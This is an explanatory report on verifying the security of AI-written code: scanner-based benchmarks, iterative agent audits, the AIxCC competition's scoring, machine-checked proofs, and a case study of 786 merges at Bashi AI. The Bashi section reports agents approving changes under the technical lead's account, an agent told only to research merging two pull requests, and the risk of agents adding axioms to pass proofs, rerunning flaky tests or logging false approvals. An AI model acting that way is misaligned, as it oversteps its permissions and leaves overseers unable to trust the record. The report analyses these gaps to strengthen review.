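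The task description had asked for that assertion. Chen and colleagues used a language model to write the descriptions from the original commits, and this one repeated part of the original mistake. The benchmark therefore also measures, to some extent, whether agents notice flaws in their instructions, which is a useful skill but a different one from writing secure code to a sound specification.

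Semgrep caught new risks. In a task that involved writing a file to a temporary directory, SWE-agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 also used a shell command to make sure the directory existed, which nobody had requested. Semgrep flagged a possible command injection. The exploit could not have caught this because it tests only for the historical flaw.

Chen and colleagues call such patches "suspicious" rather than vulnerable, and they inspected 120 of the flagged programs by hand. They judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions, and 49.6% harmless, so some patches were rejected wrongly. But only 4.9% of all patches were labeled suspicious, so these false alarms can't explain much of the low overall score. The benchmark may also accept vulnerable patches, because it counts a patch as secure if one exploit fails and Semgrep finds nothing new, and the detection rates above give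 little reason to rely on the Semgrep check.

The results also don't show how many of the proven flaws Semgrep would have caught, because a patch that fails to stop the exploit counts as vulnerable whether or not Semgrep flagged it. That number would help anyone who relies on clean scans.

These models are from 2025, and agents have improved much since then. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) evaluates six frontier agents on 150 real vulnerability scenarios, each turned into three tasks: writing a function, a file, or a change across a repository. It reports that their code is usually functionally correct but "rarely secure". The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly, but newer agents appear to have improved more at writing code that works than at writing code that is secure.

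### Flaws that no rule describes

Suppose the agent repairs the shop's search endpoint like this:

```python
sql = "SELECT item FROM orders WHERE item LIKE ?"
rows = db.execute(sql, (f"%{q}%",)).fetchall()
```

The query passes the search text as a parameter, so SQL injection is impossible. But the agent has dropped the condition `owner = ?`, so every customer can now search everyone's orders. This leak is as bad as the one from the injection and requires no attack. ExampleScan reports nothing, because customer text never becomes part of the query. The flaw can't be detected from these lines alone, because they don't show that orders are private to the customer who placed them.

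The blog post *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) gives a similar reason why scanners routinely miss flaws in permissions and design: finding them requires knowledge of the whole system and of who may do what. Scanners miss errors in business logic for the same reason. If a refund page lets a customer return the same kettle twice, every function call on the page may still be safe. A scanner also won't notice that a new search box ignores what the customer types, because ignoring the input doesn't create a vulnerability.

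A team can turn some of this knowledge into rules. For example, a custom Semgrep rule could require every query on the `orders` table to filter by owner. The free analysers in Wynter's experiment had no custom rules of this kind. The rule would catch the missing condition, but it would accept a query that takes the owner's number from the web request, where a customer can change it. A test with two customers, each with one order, would catch both mistakes.

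### When the scanner is the judge

A scanner can check thousands of programs overnight, so many studies of AI-written code use one instead of exploits or human experts. The best-known results come from Veracode, which sells code scanning. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average "security pass rate" of 56%, almost unchanged from 55% in the company's first report. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%.

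Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment, and the function can be written securely or insecurely. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code, so a "pass" means that this scanner did not report a flaw.

The 56% is easy to misread as the share of AI-written code that is secure. Veracode chose tasks in which a particular mistake is possible, whereas much everyday code has no database query or web page to get wrong. Its result also depends heavily on the mix of flaws:

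| Type of flaw | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (untrusted text runs as code in a visitor's browser) | 15% |
| Log injection (untrusted text forges entries in a log) | 12% |

With only the first two types, the average would be 85%. With only the last two, it would be about 14%. (The four rates average 49%, not 56%, even though each type has the same number of tasks, so the two figures presumably cover different sets of models.)

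A low pass rate can also mean that the scanner is strict. The risk from log injection, for example, depends on where the text ends up. Some logging systems escape line breaks, so an attacker can't forge an entry, but a scanner that analyzes only one function may not detect which system the program uses. Conversely, if a model wrote a safe query without the owner condition, the code would pass. A function can also pass without doing what the comment described.

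Veracode tested the models without agents, extra tools or human review, according to *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for its report. An agent that could run Veracode's scanner and fix the code it flags would presumably score far higher, but the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues suggests that the score would then be weak evidence of security.

The report is more useful for comparing models, since all of them were given the same tasks and checked by the same scanner. The gap between 68% and 50% is probably real. But six of the 11 models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%, a difference of only two or three tasks out of 80, so their order means little. Veracode also has a commercial interest in concluding that companies should scan AI-written code. That conclusion is reasonable anyway, but a scanner's score can't show how many vulnerabilities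 the scanner misses.

The choice of scanner can change a benchmark's result a lot. *SecDrift* (2026) ran two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, on generated programs and counted a program as vulnerable if either one reported anything. Bandit flagged all 515 of the programs counted as vulnerable, and Semgrep flagged 363 of them. With Semgrep alone, the reported vulnerability rate would have been 30% lower for the same code. *SecDrift* explicitly defines its "vulnerability rate" as a rate of scanner flags.

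A scanner's overall pass rate can be accurate even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In *Persistent Human Feedback*, Semgrep passed 60% of the samples and people passed 61%, but they agreed on only 65% of the individual samples. The overall rates were close because Semgrep's misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out. That might be good enough for a researcher estimating an average, but a merge gate needs a correct verdict on each change.

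A scanner can assess code accurately when its rules fit the task. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL queries, 12 of them written for its specific test scenarios. In a manual check of 40 programs, CodeQL misclassified three, with one false positive and two false negatives. But a scanner can detect only the kinds of flaws that its rule writers anticipated. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) aimed to test for the 25 most important types of weakness, but CodeQL covered only some of them, so the study added a language model as a second judge.

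### Auditing until nothing is left to report

A team could respond to a scanner's misses by checking the same code repeatedly. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used repeated checks with a fixed stopping rule. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, rewrote ten Linux utilities in C from their manuals. Separate agents first audited each program against its manual. Another agent then audited it for security, and a coding agent repaired the problems. The cycle repeated until an audit reported no problems of high or medium severity, with a limit of 20 rounds.

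The security auditors did more than a conventional scanner does. They read the source code, worked out which inputs might reach a suspicious line, and ran the program on those inputs with tools that detect memory errors. In the file-transfer program tnftp, one auditor noticed that a malicious server could send text that the user's terminal would treat as commands.

Single rounds were unreliable, however. In the text viewer less, one round led to a fix for a file the program never closed. The next round found three more cases of the same mistake, and another turned up two rounds later. The smallest programs needed one or two rounds, while the build tool make needed 14.

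The researchers then fuzzed the finished programs, feeding them large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes and hangs. They had not let the auditors use fuzzing, so this was an independent check. The AI-written programs had five distinct failures, and the latest human-written versions had 19.

Three of the five failures came from existing libraries that the human-written versions also use. The fourth was a calculation in the calculator dc that practically never finishes in either version. Only the fifth was a fault in the agent's own code. Its version of ptx, which builds an index of the words in a text, used such a slow algorithm that it ran for more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file without line breaks. Fuzzing found no memory errors in the agent-written code, a much better result than SecureVibeBench would suggest.

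It is hard to say how much of this was due to the stopping rule, because Shafique and colleagues didn't fuzz versions from before the security audits, and their method also included careful planning, secure coding rules and experienced supervisors. Some AI-written programs also avoided a crash by doing less. For example, the AI-written tnftp silently discards accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt, so it never reaches a library bug that crashes the original. Fuzzing doesn't count this as a failure, because it detects only crashes and hangs. It also tests only some of the possible inputs, whereas a machine-checked proof, covered in the next section, can rule out a type of error for all of them.

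The rule's weakness is that it ends the process at the first audit that finds nothing, even if flaws remain. Suppose one flaw remains and each audit has a 40% chance of missing it. Stopping after one clean audit leaves the flaw in place 40% of the time. Requiring two clean audits in a row reduces this to 16%, if their mistakes are independent. Two audits by the same model will probably miss some of the same flaws, so a different kind of second check, such as fuzzing, would be better.

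Missing features were harder to catch than security flaws. The agent's version of `less` accepted 11 command-line options that had no effect. Four audits against the manual missed them, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The agent's version of `make` passed all of the agent's own tests and went through more than 20 such audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. The repairs took about another week.

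## Evidence that can be re-run: the AI Cyber Challenge and machine-checked proofs

If a reviewer doubts a SARIF finding, running the same scanner again rarely helps, because it applies the same rules to the same code. An input that crashes the program is more convincing, since anyone can run it and watch the crash. A machine-checked proof shows that a certain type of failure cannot happen, and anyone can confirm this by running the checker. Most of the points in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025, depended on crashing inputs. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

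### The tasks in the final

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, which seven of the 42 entrants reached. The systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects, such as curl and Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

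Some challenges covered a whole repository. Others came with a diff, like an ordinary pull request, and only flaws that the diff introduced or revealed counted. A revealed flaw could be in old code. For example, *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a diff that exposes an existing flaw just by activating a feature. GitHub's merge rule would ignore a finding there because the flawed lines did not change.

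DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines four things that a system could submit for points:

- A triggering input, which DARPA calls a "proof of vulnerability", consists of bytes that make the program crash. A harness, a small program that feeds data into the project's code, delivers them.
- A patch removes the flaw and keeps the program's intended functionality.
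- A SARIF assessment answers whether a report from the organisers describes a real problem at the place it names. The reports came without triggering inputs, and some were false.
- A bundle links an input, a patch and a SARIF report that concern the same flaw.

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), by the team that finished second, calls triggering inputs the foundation of the scoring because they show that the flaw can be triggered. To make an input repeatable, a system also had to name the harness and the build options. Even then, one flaw planted in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, crashes the program only on the second run. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs only once and discarded a valid input because the program didn't crash.

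### One bundle, worked through

Suppose the web shop makes thumbnails of product photos with a small C program:

```c
int read_row(FILE *f, uint16_t width, uint8_t bytes_per_pixel) {
    unsigned char row[4096];
    fread(row, 1, width * bytes_per_pixel, f);
    /* shrink the row, then return 0 */
}
```

Both numbers come from the photo file. ExampleScan flags the call to `fread` because a file could make it read more than the 4,096 bytes that `row` can hold. The finding gives the location of the call, but code elsewhere might already reject such files.

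The agent then creates a photo 5,000 pixels wide with one byte per pixel. The program writes past the end of `row`, and a sanitizer (a build option that stops the program at a memory error) reports the overflow. This proves the flaw exists, even to a reviewer who doesn't trust ExampleScan.

For the patch, the agent adds `if (width > 4096) return -1;` before the call. The photo no longer crashes the program, and the tests with ordinary photos pass. But the new check counts pixels, whereas the array's limit is in bytes. A photo that is 2,000 pixels wide with three bytes per pixel still writes 6,000 bytes. Other patches fail in other ways:

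| Change to `read_row` | 5,000 pixels × 1 byte | 2,000 × 3 | 3,000 × 3 | Ordinary photo, 1,000 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Overflow | Overflow | Overflow | Works |
| Reject widths over 4,096 | Rejected | Overflow | Overflow | Works |
| Enlarge `row` to 8,192 bytes | Works | Works | Overflow | Works |
| Reject every photo | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Reject if width × bytes per pixel is over 4,096 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Works |

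In the final, a patch earned points only if it stopped every known input that triggered the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers. A rival's 2,000-pixel photo would therefore have exposed the width check. The larger array would still have passed unless someone had submitted the 3,000-pixel photo.

Teams could earn up to 2 points for an input, 6 for a patch and 1 for a SARIF assessment. Each value fell to half by the deadline. A correct bundle added half the combined value of its input and patch, plus 3 points if it linked all three items. A wrong link made the bundle's score negative. DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate.

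If `read_row` were the only flaw in a challenge and the agent submitted everything at once, the correct patch would earn (2 + 6 + 1 + 7) × 1 = 16 points. With the width check instead, the patch earns nothing and the bundle loses 1 point. Two of the four submissions are inaccurate, so the multiplier falls to 0.94 and the score is (2 + 0 + 1 − 1) × 0.94, or about 1.9. The scoring thus treats a plausible but incomplete patch as a failure, whereas an ordinary merge gate with one test would accept it.

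### What the systems found

DARPA credits the teams with finding 54 planted flaws and patching 43 of them. The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4. The gap is a weaker measure of skill than it seems, because several systems failed partway through. One likely cause of the failures was Wireshark, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space.

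The results on diffs are the most relevant to pull requests. Zhang and colleagues later found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with ordinary fuzzing. The teams' systems found 22 that this fuzzing missed, and 15 of those were in challenges with a diff. A diff apparently helps a language model work out where to look.

Linking the items in each bundle was fairly easy, since most systems had developed each patch from a particular input. Of 99 bundles, 91 were correct. Seven of the other eight failed because the patch didn't work.

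### Patches that pass and are still wrong

To see which of the planted flaws the teams' systems should have been able to repair, Zhang and colleagues also gave two agents the crash log and triggering input for each flaw. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A patch had to compile, stop the input from causing the crash and pass the project's tests. Experts then read the patches that passed and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) to be wrong, and 26 of the 57 (46%) from MultiRetrieval, a simpler agent. The more accurate finalists had error rates of 16% to 21%. Those teams typically tested patches against several inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch.

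Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the experiment with ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026. The best combination repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. About 20% of its passing patches were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little. Stronger models have also come out since.

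The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand and sorted the 145 that passed but were wrong. Some had more than one problem:

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Stopped the crash but left its cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relied on an unsuitable function or type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong security measure | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

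Testing with more inputs that trigger the bug would catch many of the weak checks, as the 2,000-pixel photo does. But it would do little about the largest group, because a program that misbehaves without crashing passes every such test. In one Wireshark challenge, many agents kept relying on a packet length that the attacker controls. Avoiding that mistake requires knowing which of the project's functions return trustworthy values, and the crash log doesn't include that information.

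The error rate is even higher when the triggering input is the only check. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this method inflated the success rate on a benchmark by a factor of 1.83 on average, which means that only about 55 of 100 apparent successes would be real.

Team Atlanta also collected passing patches from several agents and had a model choose the best one for each flaw, without telling it which were correct. The choices generally matched or beat the best single agent, and three candidates worked about as well as ten. A human reviewer could also compare candidate patches, since a patch that limits width looks much more suspicious next to one that limits bytes.

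### Sorting true findings from false ones

The organisers sent out 13 SARIF reports, eight true and five false. Two teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, relied mainly on a language model's judgement and answered all 13, getting 10 and 9 right respectively. Calling every report true would have got 8 right. With so few reports, the 95% interval for 10 out of 13 runs from 46% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether the model's judgement was very good or useless.

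Team Atlanta's system confirmed a report only if it could match the report to a triggering input. It confirmed six of the eight true reports, but also two of the five false ones. In those two cases, the crashes were real, but the system had wrongly matched them to the reports. A triggering input therefore proves that the program has a flaw, but somebody still has to check that it is the flaw the report describes. The system left the remaining five reports unanswered, because failing to find an input doesn't show that none exists.

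A merge gate that needs an answer for every finding can't leave five open forever, but letting a model dismiss them is risky. The scoring rules gave one point for either a correct confirmation or a correct dismissal, but at a gate the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If the model wrongly keeps a false finding, a developer spends a few minutes on it and probably notices the error. If the model wrongly dismisses a true finding, the flaw enters the protected branch and the suppression hides it from later readers. This is a realistic worry, since about a fifth of the inspected dismissals by Joos and colleagues' agent were wrong.

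Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sorts 100 findings, of which 40 are true and 60 are false. It gets 10% of each kind wrong, dismissing 4 true findings and leaving 6 false ones open. At ten minutes per finding, its 58 dismissals (54 false findings and 4 true ones) save the team 580 minutes. The team loses time overall if the four missed flaws take more than 145 minutes each, on average, to deal with later, and a leak of customers' orders would take far longer than that.

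Theori's system marked a report as false by default if it matched nothing the system had found, and changed the answer if evidence turned up later. That is reasonable in a contest with a deadline, but at a gate the code change might be live before the correction arrives. It is safer to have a model rank the findings and search for triggering inputs, and a person approve each dismissal. Anthropic (2026) reports that people at outside security firms help triage Claude's findings in other people's software and notify the maintainers.

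### What a proof checker verifies

A dismissal would be much easier to trust if it came with evidence that no input can trigger the flaw. Testing can't provide this, but a proof can. For `read_row`, the statement to prove might be:

*For every width and every number of bytes per pixel, if the program reaches `fread`, then width × bytes per pixel is at most 4,096.*

With the correct patch, the proof is short. The program reaches `fread` only if the check did not reject the photo, and the check rejects every product over 4,096. With the patch that checks only the width, the agent would have to derive the statement from "width is at most 4,096" alone. The 2,000-pixel photo shows that it doesn't follow, so no valid proof exists.

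A loop may run any number of times, so the proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass if it was true before that pass. Proving those two things covers a loop of any length, so a finite proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test.

A proof checker reads a statement and its proof, and verifies that each step follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models, because if the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. The checker is small, so experts can examine it far more thoroughly than they could each proof.

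Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then wrote proofs of them for Rocq, an established proof checker. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

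Attempting the proofs was useful even where the first version of the code failed, because a proof that can't be completed often points to a bug. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. The proofs apply to the repaired code, so they don't protect anyone still running the old version.

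Nobody could review 180 million lines of proofs, but a sound checker makes that unnecessary. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone. If agents can now do most of the work, the scarce resource becomes people who can tell whether the statement being proved is the right one.

### What the statement leaves out

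EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property. For inputs under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is a strong result about a large number of inputs. Each part of the sentence also sets a limit:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library. If the shop calls a function that none of these fuzz tests reach, the proofs don't apply to it.
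- An input of 64 MB or more could still crash the program.
- The proofs concern compiled RISC-V code. This removes the need to trust the compiler, but most web servers have x86 or ARM processors and would run different machine code.
- The model of the processor and of Linux could contain mistakes.
- A program can give wrong answers without crashing. The version of `read_row` that rejects every photo satisfies the property perfectly.

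Some proofs establish more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method follows the published specification. The programming blog kirancodes quotes a theorem that lean-zip, another compression library, returns any data under 1 GB unchanged after compressing and decompressing it.

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, even though they compress nothing. The theorem also covers only data that the library itself compressed, whereas an attacker would upload a file that no legitimate compressor produced. The blog's author did not rely on the proof alone, and had an agent attack the library with more than 105 million fuzzing runs.

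This is why a person has to read the specification. The checker can confirm that the code satisfies the specification, but not that the specification describes what the team wanted. The person also has to make sure that the agent proved the statement the team wrote. An agent that gets stuck could still produce a file that passes by adding the assumption that no photo is wider than 1,000 pixels, or by declaring the difficult step as an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof.

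gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a directory of their own and using separate tools to check AI-written proofs against them, both locally and on GitHub. A merge gate can enforce this by letting agents edit proofs but not statements. Where the statement comes from a fuzz test, as in Anthropic's project, the fuzz test needs the same protection. DARPA had a similar rule: a patch could not change the harness or the tests.

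The report should also list the axioms and other assumptions. A review by the Ethereum Foundation gives such a list for one set of proofs about software that runs RISC-V programs. The listed assumptions include the correctness of the proof checker's core and of the translation of the official RISC-V specification used in the proofs. A reviewer can read a page of assumptions in a few minutes, while the proof takes longer.

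### Four kinds of evidence compared

For a change to `read_row`, a team might have any of these:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | What to keep for a re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The code matches a tool's rule at a certain place | Whether any input can do harm there | Revision, tool version and settings |
| Triggering input | At least one input makes this build fail | The cause, and what other inputs do | The input, harness and build options |
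| Passing test | One input gives the expected result | What other inputs do | The test, revision and environment |
| Proof | No input within the bounds violates the stated property, if the assumptions hold | Everything outside the statement | Statement, proof, assumptions, checker version and compiled program |

A triggering input should outweigh any number of passing tests, because a program can handle a thousand ordinary photos correctly and still fail on the 5,000-pixel one. After the repair, that photo becomes a regression test. If a triggering input contradicts a proof about the same compiled program, then the model, an assumption or the checker is wrong.

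Most changes to the shop don't need a proof yet. A proof of the 4,096-byte limit would be worth having for the thumbnail code, which reads files from strangers and can corrupt memory. For the search endpoint, a no-crash proof would not rule out the leak of other customers' orders. Someone would first have to specify that every returned order belongs to the customer who asked, and the two-customer test would then take much less work than a proof.

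## One company's merge records: 786 pull requests at Bashi AI

Unlike a triggering input, an approval cannot be checked by running it again. GitHub records which account approved a change, at which revision and when, and readers usually assume that the account's owner made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this assumption at Bashi AI, a London startup where agents had a part in most pull requests. In the last two weeks of the study, every change that entered the main branch met the company's review rule, but for 27% of those changes the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the company's technical lead.

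### The company and its records

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor evaluates a company's controls. The criteria, set out in the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

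One criterion, CC8.1, covers software changes. Under it, a company "documents, tests, approves, and implements" its changes, among other steps (Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019). The criterion doesn't require review by a second person, but Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. Bashi chose to meet the criterion by showing that someone other than the author had approved each change.

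The engineering team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another coordinated the work and ran the merges. All these sessions used Manji's GitHub account. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from Manji's account, which agents used for nearly everything. Saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, available from 14 September, support this inference by showing that an agent opened 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests that they could cover. Of the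 remaining 129 pull requests, 63 came from a dependency bot and 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a marker. Some of those 66 probably also contain agents' work.

Manji also searched the transcripts for commands that approved or merged a pull request and matched each one to an event on GitHub. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

The study covers one repository at one firm, and Manji, an employee of the firm, wrote it. Manji also directed the agents, chose which incidents to report, and manages the two engineers who answered the study's short survey. No auditor has assessed the evidence. But the main counts come from GitHub's records, and many of them are unflattering to the company. They show that these problems happen in a real team, but not how common they are in other teams.

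### Recomputing the gate

On the main and production branches, Bashi's merge gate required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of a check called `test`. Manji wrote an algorithm that recomputes from stored records whether each merge had both, without relying on GitHub to have enforced the rule:

1. Take the pull request's head revision at the time of the merge.
2. Collect the approvals that other accounts gave before the merge. Ignore any that GitHub dismissed or that the reviewer replaced with a later review.
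3. Check whether at least one of the remaining approvals names the head revision.
4. Collect every run of `test` on the head revision that started before the merge.
5. Take the run that started last, and check that it succeeded and finished before the merge.
6. Accept the merge only if steps 3 and 5 both succeed.

The table gives the results without the dependency bot's merges:

| Period and destination | Merges | Approval of the merged revision | Passing check on it | Both |
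|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

During the setup period, 97% of merges had a passing check, but no second account had approved 264 of the changes before the merge, and for another 22 the approval was for an older revision. A report that covered only checks would not have shown these approval problems.

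The team began working under the rule in the transition period, but enforcement was off for some merges during a security repair. Of the 18 merges that lacked the required evidence, 14 received an approval afterwards and four never did.

The perfect score for the main branch from 3 October mostly shows that enforcement stayed on, because GitHub then refuses any merge that lacks an approval or a passing check. The calculation is still useful for confirming this, and it also found the 18 exceptions. A team could run it on a schedule, since all 786 pull requests needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub.

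A passing check also rules out only the problems it tests for. On 8 October, Bashi added a test of row-level security, which limits the database rows each user can read, but this test runs only after a merge. In the web shop, a test like that could catch the search endpoint that shows customers each other's orders. If it ran only after the merge, the endpoint could reach the main branch with a perfect score.

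A test can also pass by luck. In a pull request merged just after the study period, one engineer found a test that had passed on the server but failed three of five runs locally. As with repeated AI scans, an agent that can keep rerunning such a test will probably get a pass eventually. Step 5 would accept that pass because it checks only the latest run before the merge. A team should also keep the failed runs and investigate any check that changes from fail to pass on the same revision.

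### Who approved the changes

The 263 merges into the main branch rested on these approvals:

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's, through an agent session | An engineer's, marked as agent work | 57 |
| Manji's, through an agent session | An engineer's, unmarked | 14 |

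The last two rows make up the 71 merges, or 27%, that had only an agent-submitted approval. Typically, an engineer's agent helped write a change and the engineer's account opened the pull request. Manji's review session then examined it, confirmed that the checks had passed on the head revision, and submitted an approval. GitHub recorded that the technical lead had approved the change, just as it would have if Manji had read every line and clicked the button.

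Some approvals passed on a decision that Manji had already made, while others left the decision to the session, and Manji kept no record of which were which. Nobody can now establish who decided on each of the 71 changes, so the study doesn't show that all of them entered the product without human judgement. A model had reviewed them, which is better than no review, but the company's evidence was supposed to show review by a second person.

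The other 192 merges are not a clean comparison group. Agent sessions had opened the 185 pull requests in the first row, and one engineer told Manji that review agents read the diffs, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer reported then checking the agents' findings against real data and deciding whether to approve. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so the evidence for this human decision is the engineer's own account.

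By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, and an auditor would probably sample from those. Manji expects an auditor to read these approvals as the technical lead's own and plans to disclose how agents submitted them. Disclosure seems like the minimum, since without it the company would be offering the approvals as evidence of something it can't confirm.

### Three gaps between the record and the facts

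GitHub's record of the 71 merges was accurate but incomplete. Elsewhere, the records could mislead a reader about the tests, the approved revision or the reviewer's decision.

On 1 October, a merge script wrongly logged four changes as having passed their checks. It had read each pull request's combined status summary instead of the result of `test` on the head revision. Three of the changes had failed `test` before the merge, and the fourth had no run that started in time. Enforcement was off then, so GitHub did not stop the merges. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the new code may not have caused the failures. The script now reads the named check on the head revision.

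The second case involved a stack, which is a chain of pull requests in which each one builds on the branch of the one below. Agents had built a redesign of the website as a stack of eight, and an engineer had approved all of them. On 14 October, an agent merged the upper seven downwards, one after another, in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so that pull request had a new head revision that nobody had approved and `test` had not yet checked:

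| Pull request | Merged at | First `test` run on the merged revision | Approval names the merged revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stack | 17:16:47 | 16:21:21 | Yes |
| Second from the top | 17:16:56 | 17:27:29 | No |
| Bottom, into main | 18:06:44 | 18:06:05 | Yes |

The five pull requests between the second and the bottom failed the same way the second did. These merges broke no company rule, because the rule covered only the main and production branches. The gate worked at the bottom of the stack, where GitHub dismissed the old approval, the engineer approved the combined change about half an hour later, and `test` passed before the merge.

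The risk to the product was therefore small, but the history is misleading. It shows seven merges by the technical lead, six of them with approvals for older revisions, although an agent planned and ran all seven. It also can't show whether the engineer read the combined change (1,325 lines in 56 files) as closely as the separate parts.

The third gap is that a condition written in an approval doesn't block the merge. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a wrong figure that would otherwise look valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both pull requests before anyone had met the condition. For one of them, the engineer later opened the fix as a separate pull request. Reviewers who want a fix made before the merge should request changes instead of approving.

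### Separating the decision from the account

Manji first recommends giving agents their own identities, so that an agent's approval appears under the agent's name. That alone would not stop the approval from counting, because GitHub doesn't separate the right to open pull requests from the right to review them. Manji therefore suggests a file of code owners (the accounts responsible for each part of the code) that lists only people, and a rule that requires a code owner's approval. Agents could still comment, review and merge, but each change would need an approval from an account that no agent can use.

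This would not have slowed Bashi down much. Seventy-one approvals in two weeks is about five a day, which one person can submit by hand. Reading the changes properly would take far longer, but the approvals were supposed to mean that someone had done so.

The agents should also lose access to the settings that control them. Manji's account could both change the branch rules and approve changes under them. Written instructions were a poor substitute for limited permissions. In August, an agent that had been told only to research and report merged two pull requests. Of the 45 standing corrections the team later wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text, and a technical mechanism fully enforced only three.

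The same principle applies to a log of decisions. If an agent can write "approved by the technical lead after review" in the log, the entry is only the agent's claim. The decision needs to reach the log through a channel the agent can't use.

Manji also recommends tying each piece of evidence to a revision and a time. The company would keep the commit recorded in each approval, the start and finish times of the required check, and the merged commit. A check that passes after a merge can't have justified the merge, though it may be reassuring.

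A drawback of tying approvals strictly to a revision is that small updates invalidate them. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on Bashi's non-bot pull requests after the head revision changed. In 29 cases, the new commit only brought in recent changes from the main branch. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort", which suggests these second approvals add little.

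Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, propose a more selective link. Their tool divides a repository into modules and computes a hash for each one from its own files and the hashes of the modules it imports:

hash(module) = H(its files, hashes of the modules it depends on)

H is the hash function, and modules that import each other share one hash. Suppose the shop's `orders` module imports `database` but not `help_pages`. A test result for `orders` stays valid when an agent edits `help_pages`, but becomes stale when an agent edits `database`, even if `orders` itself is unchanged.

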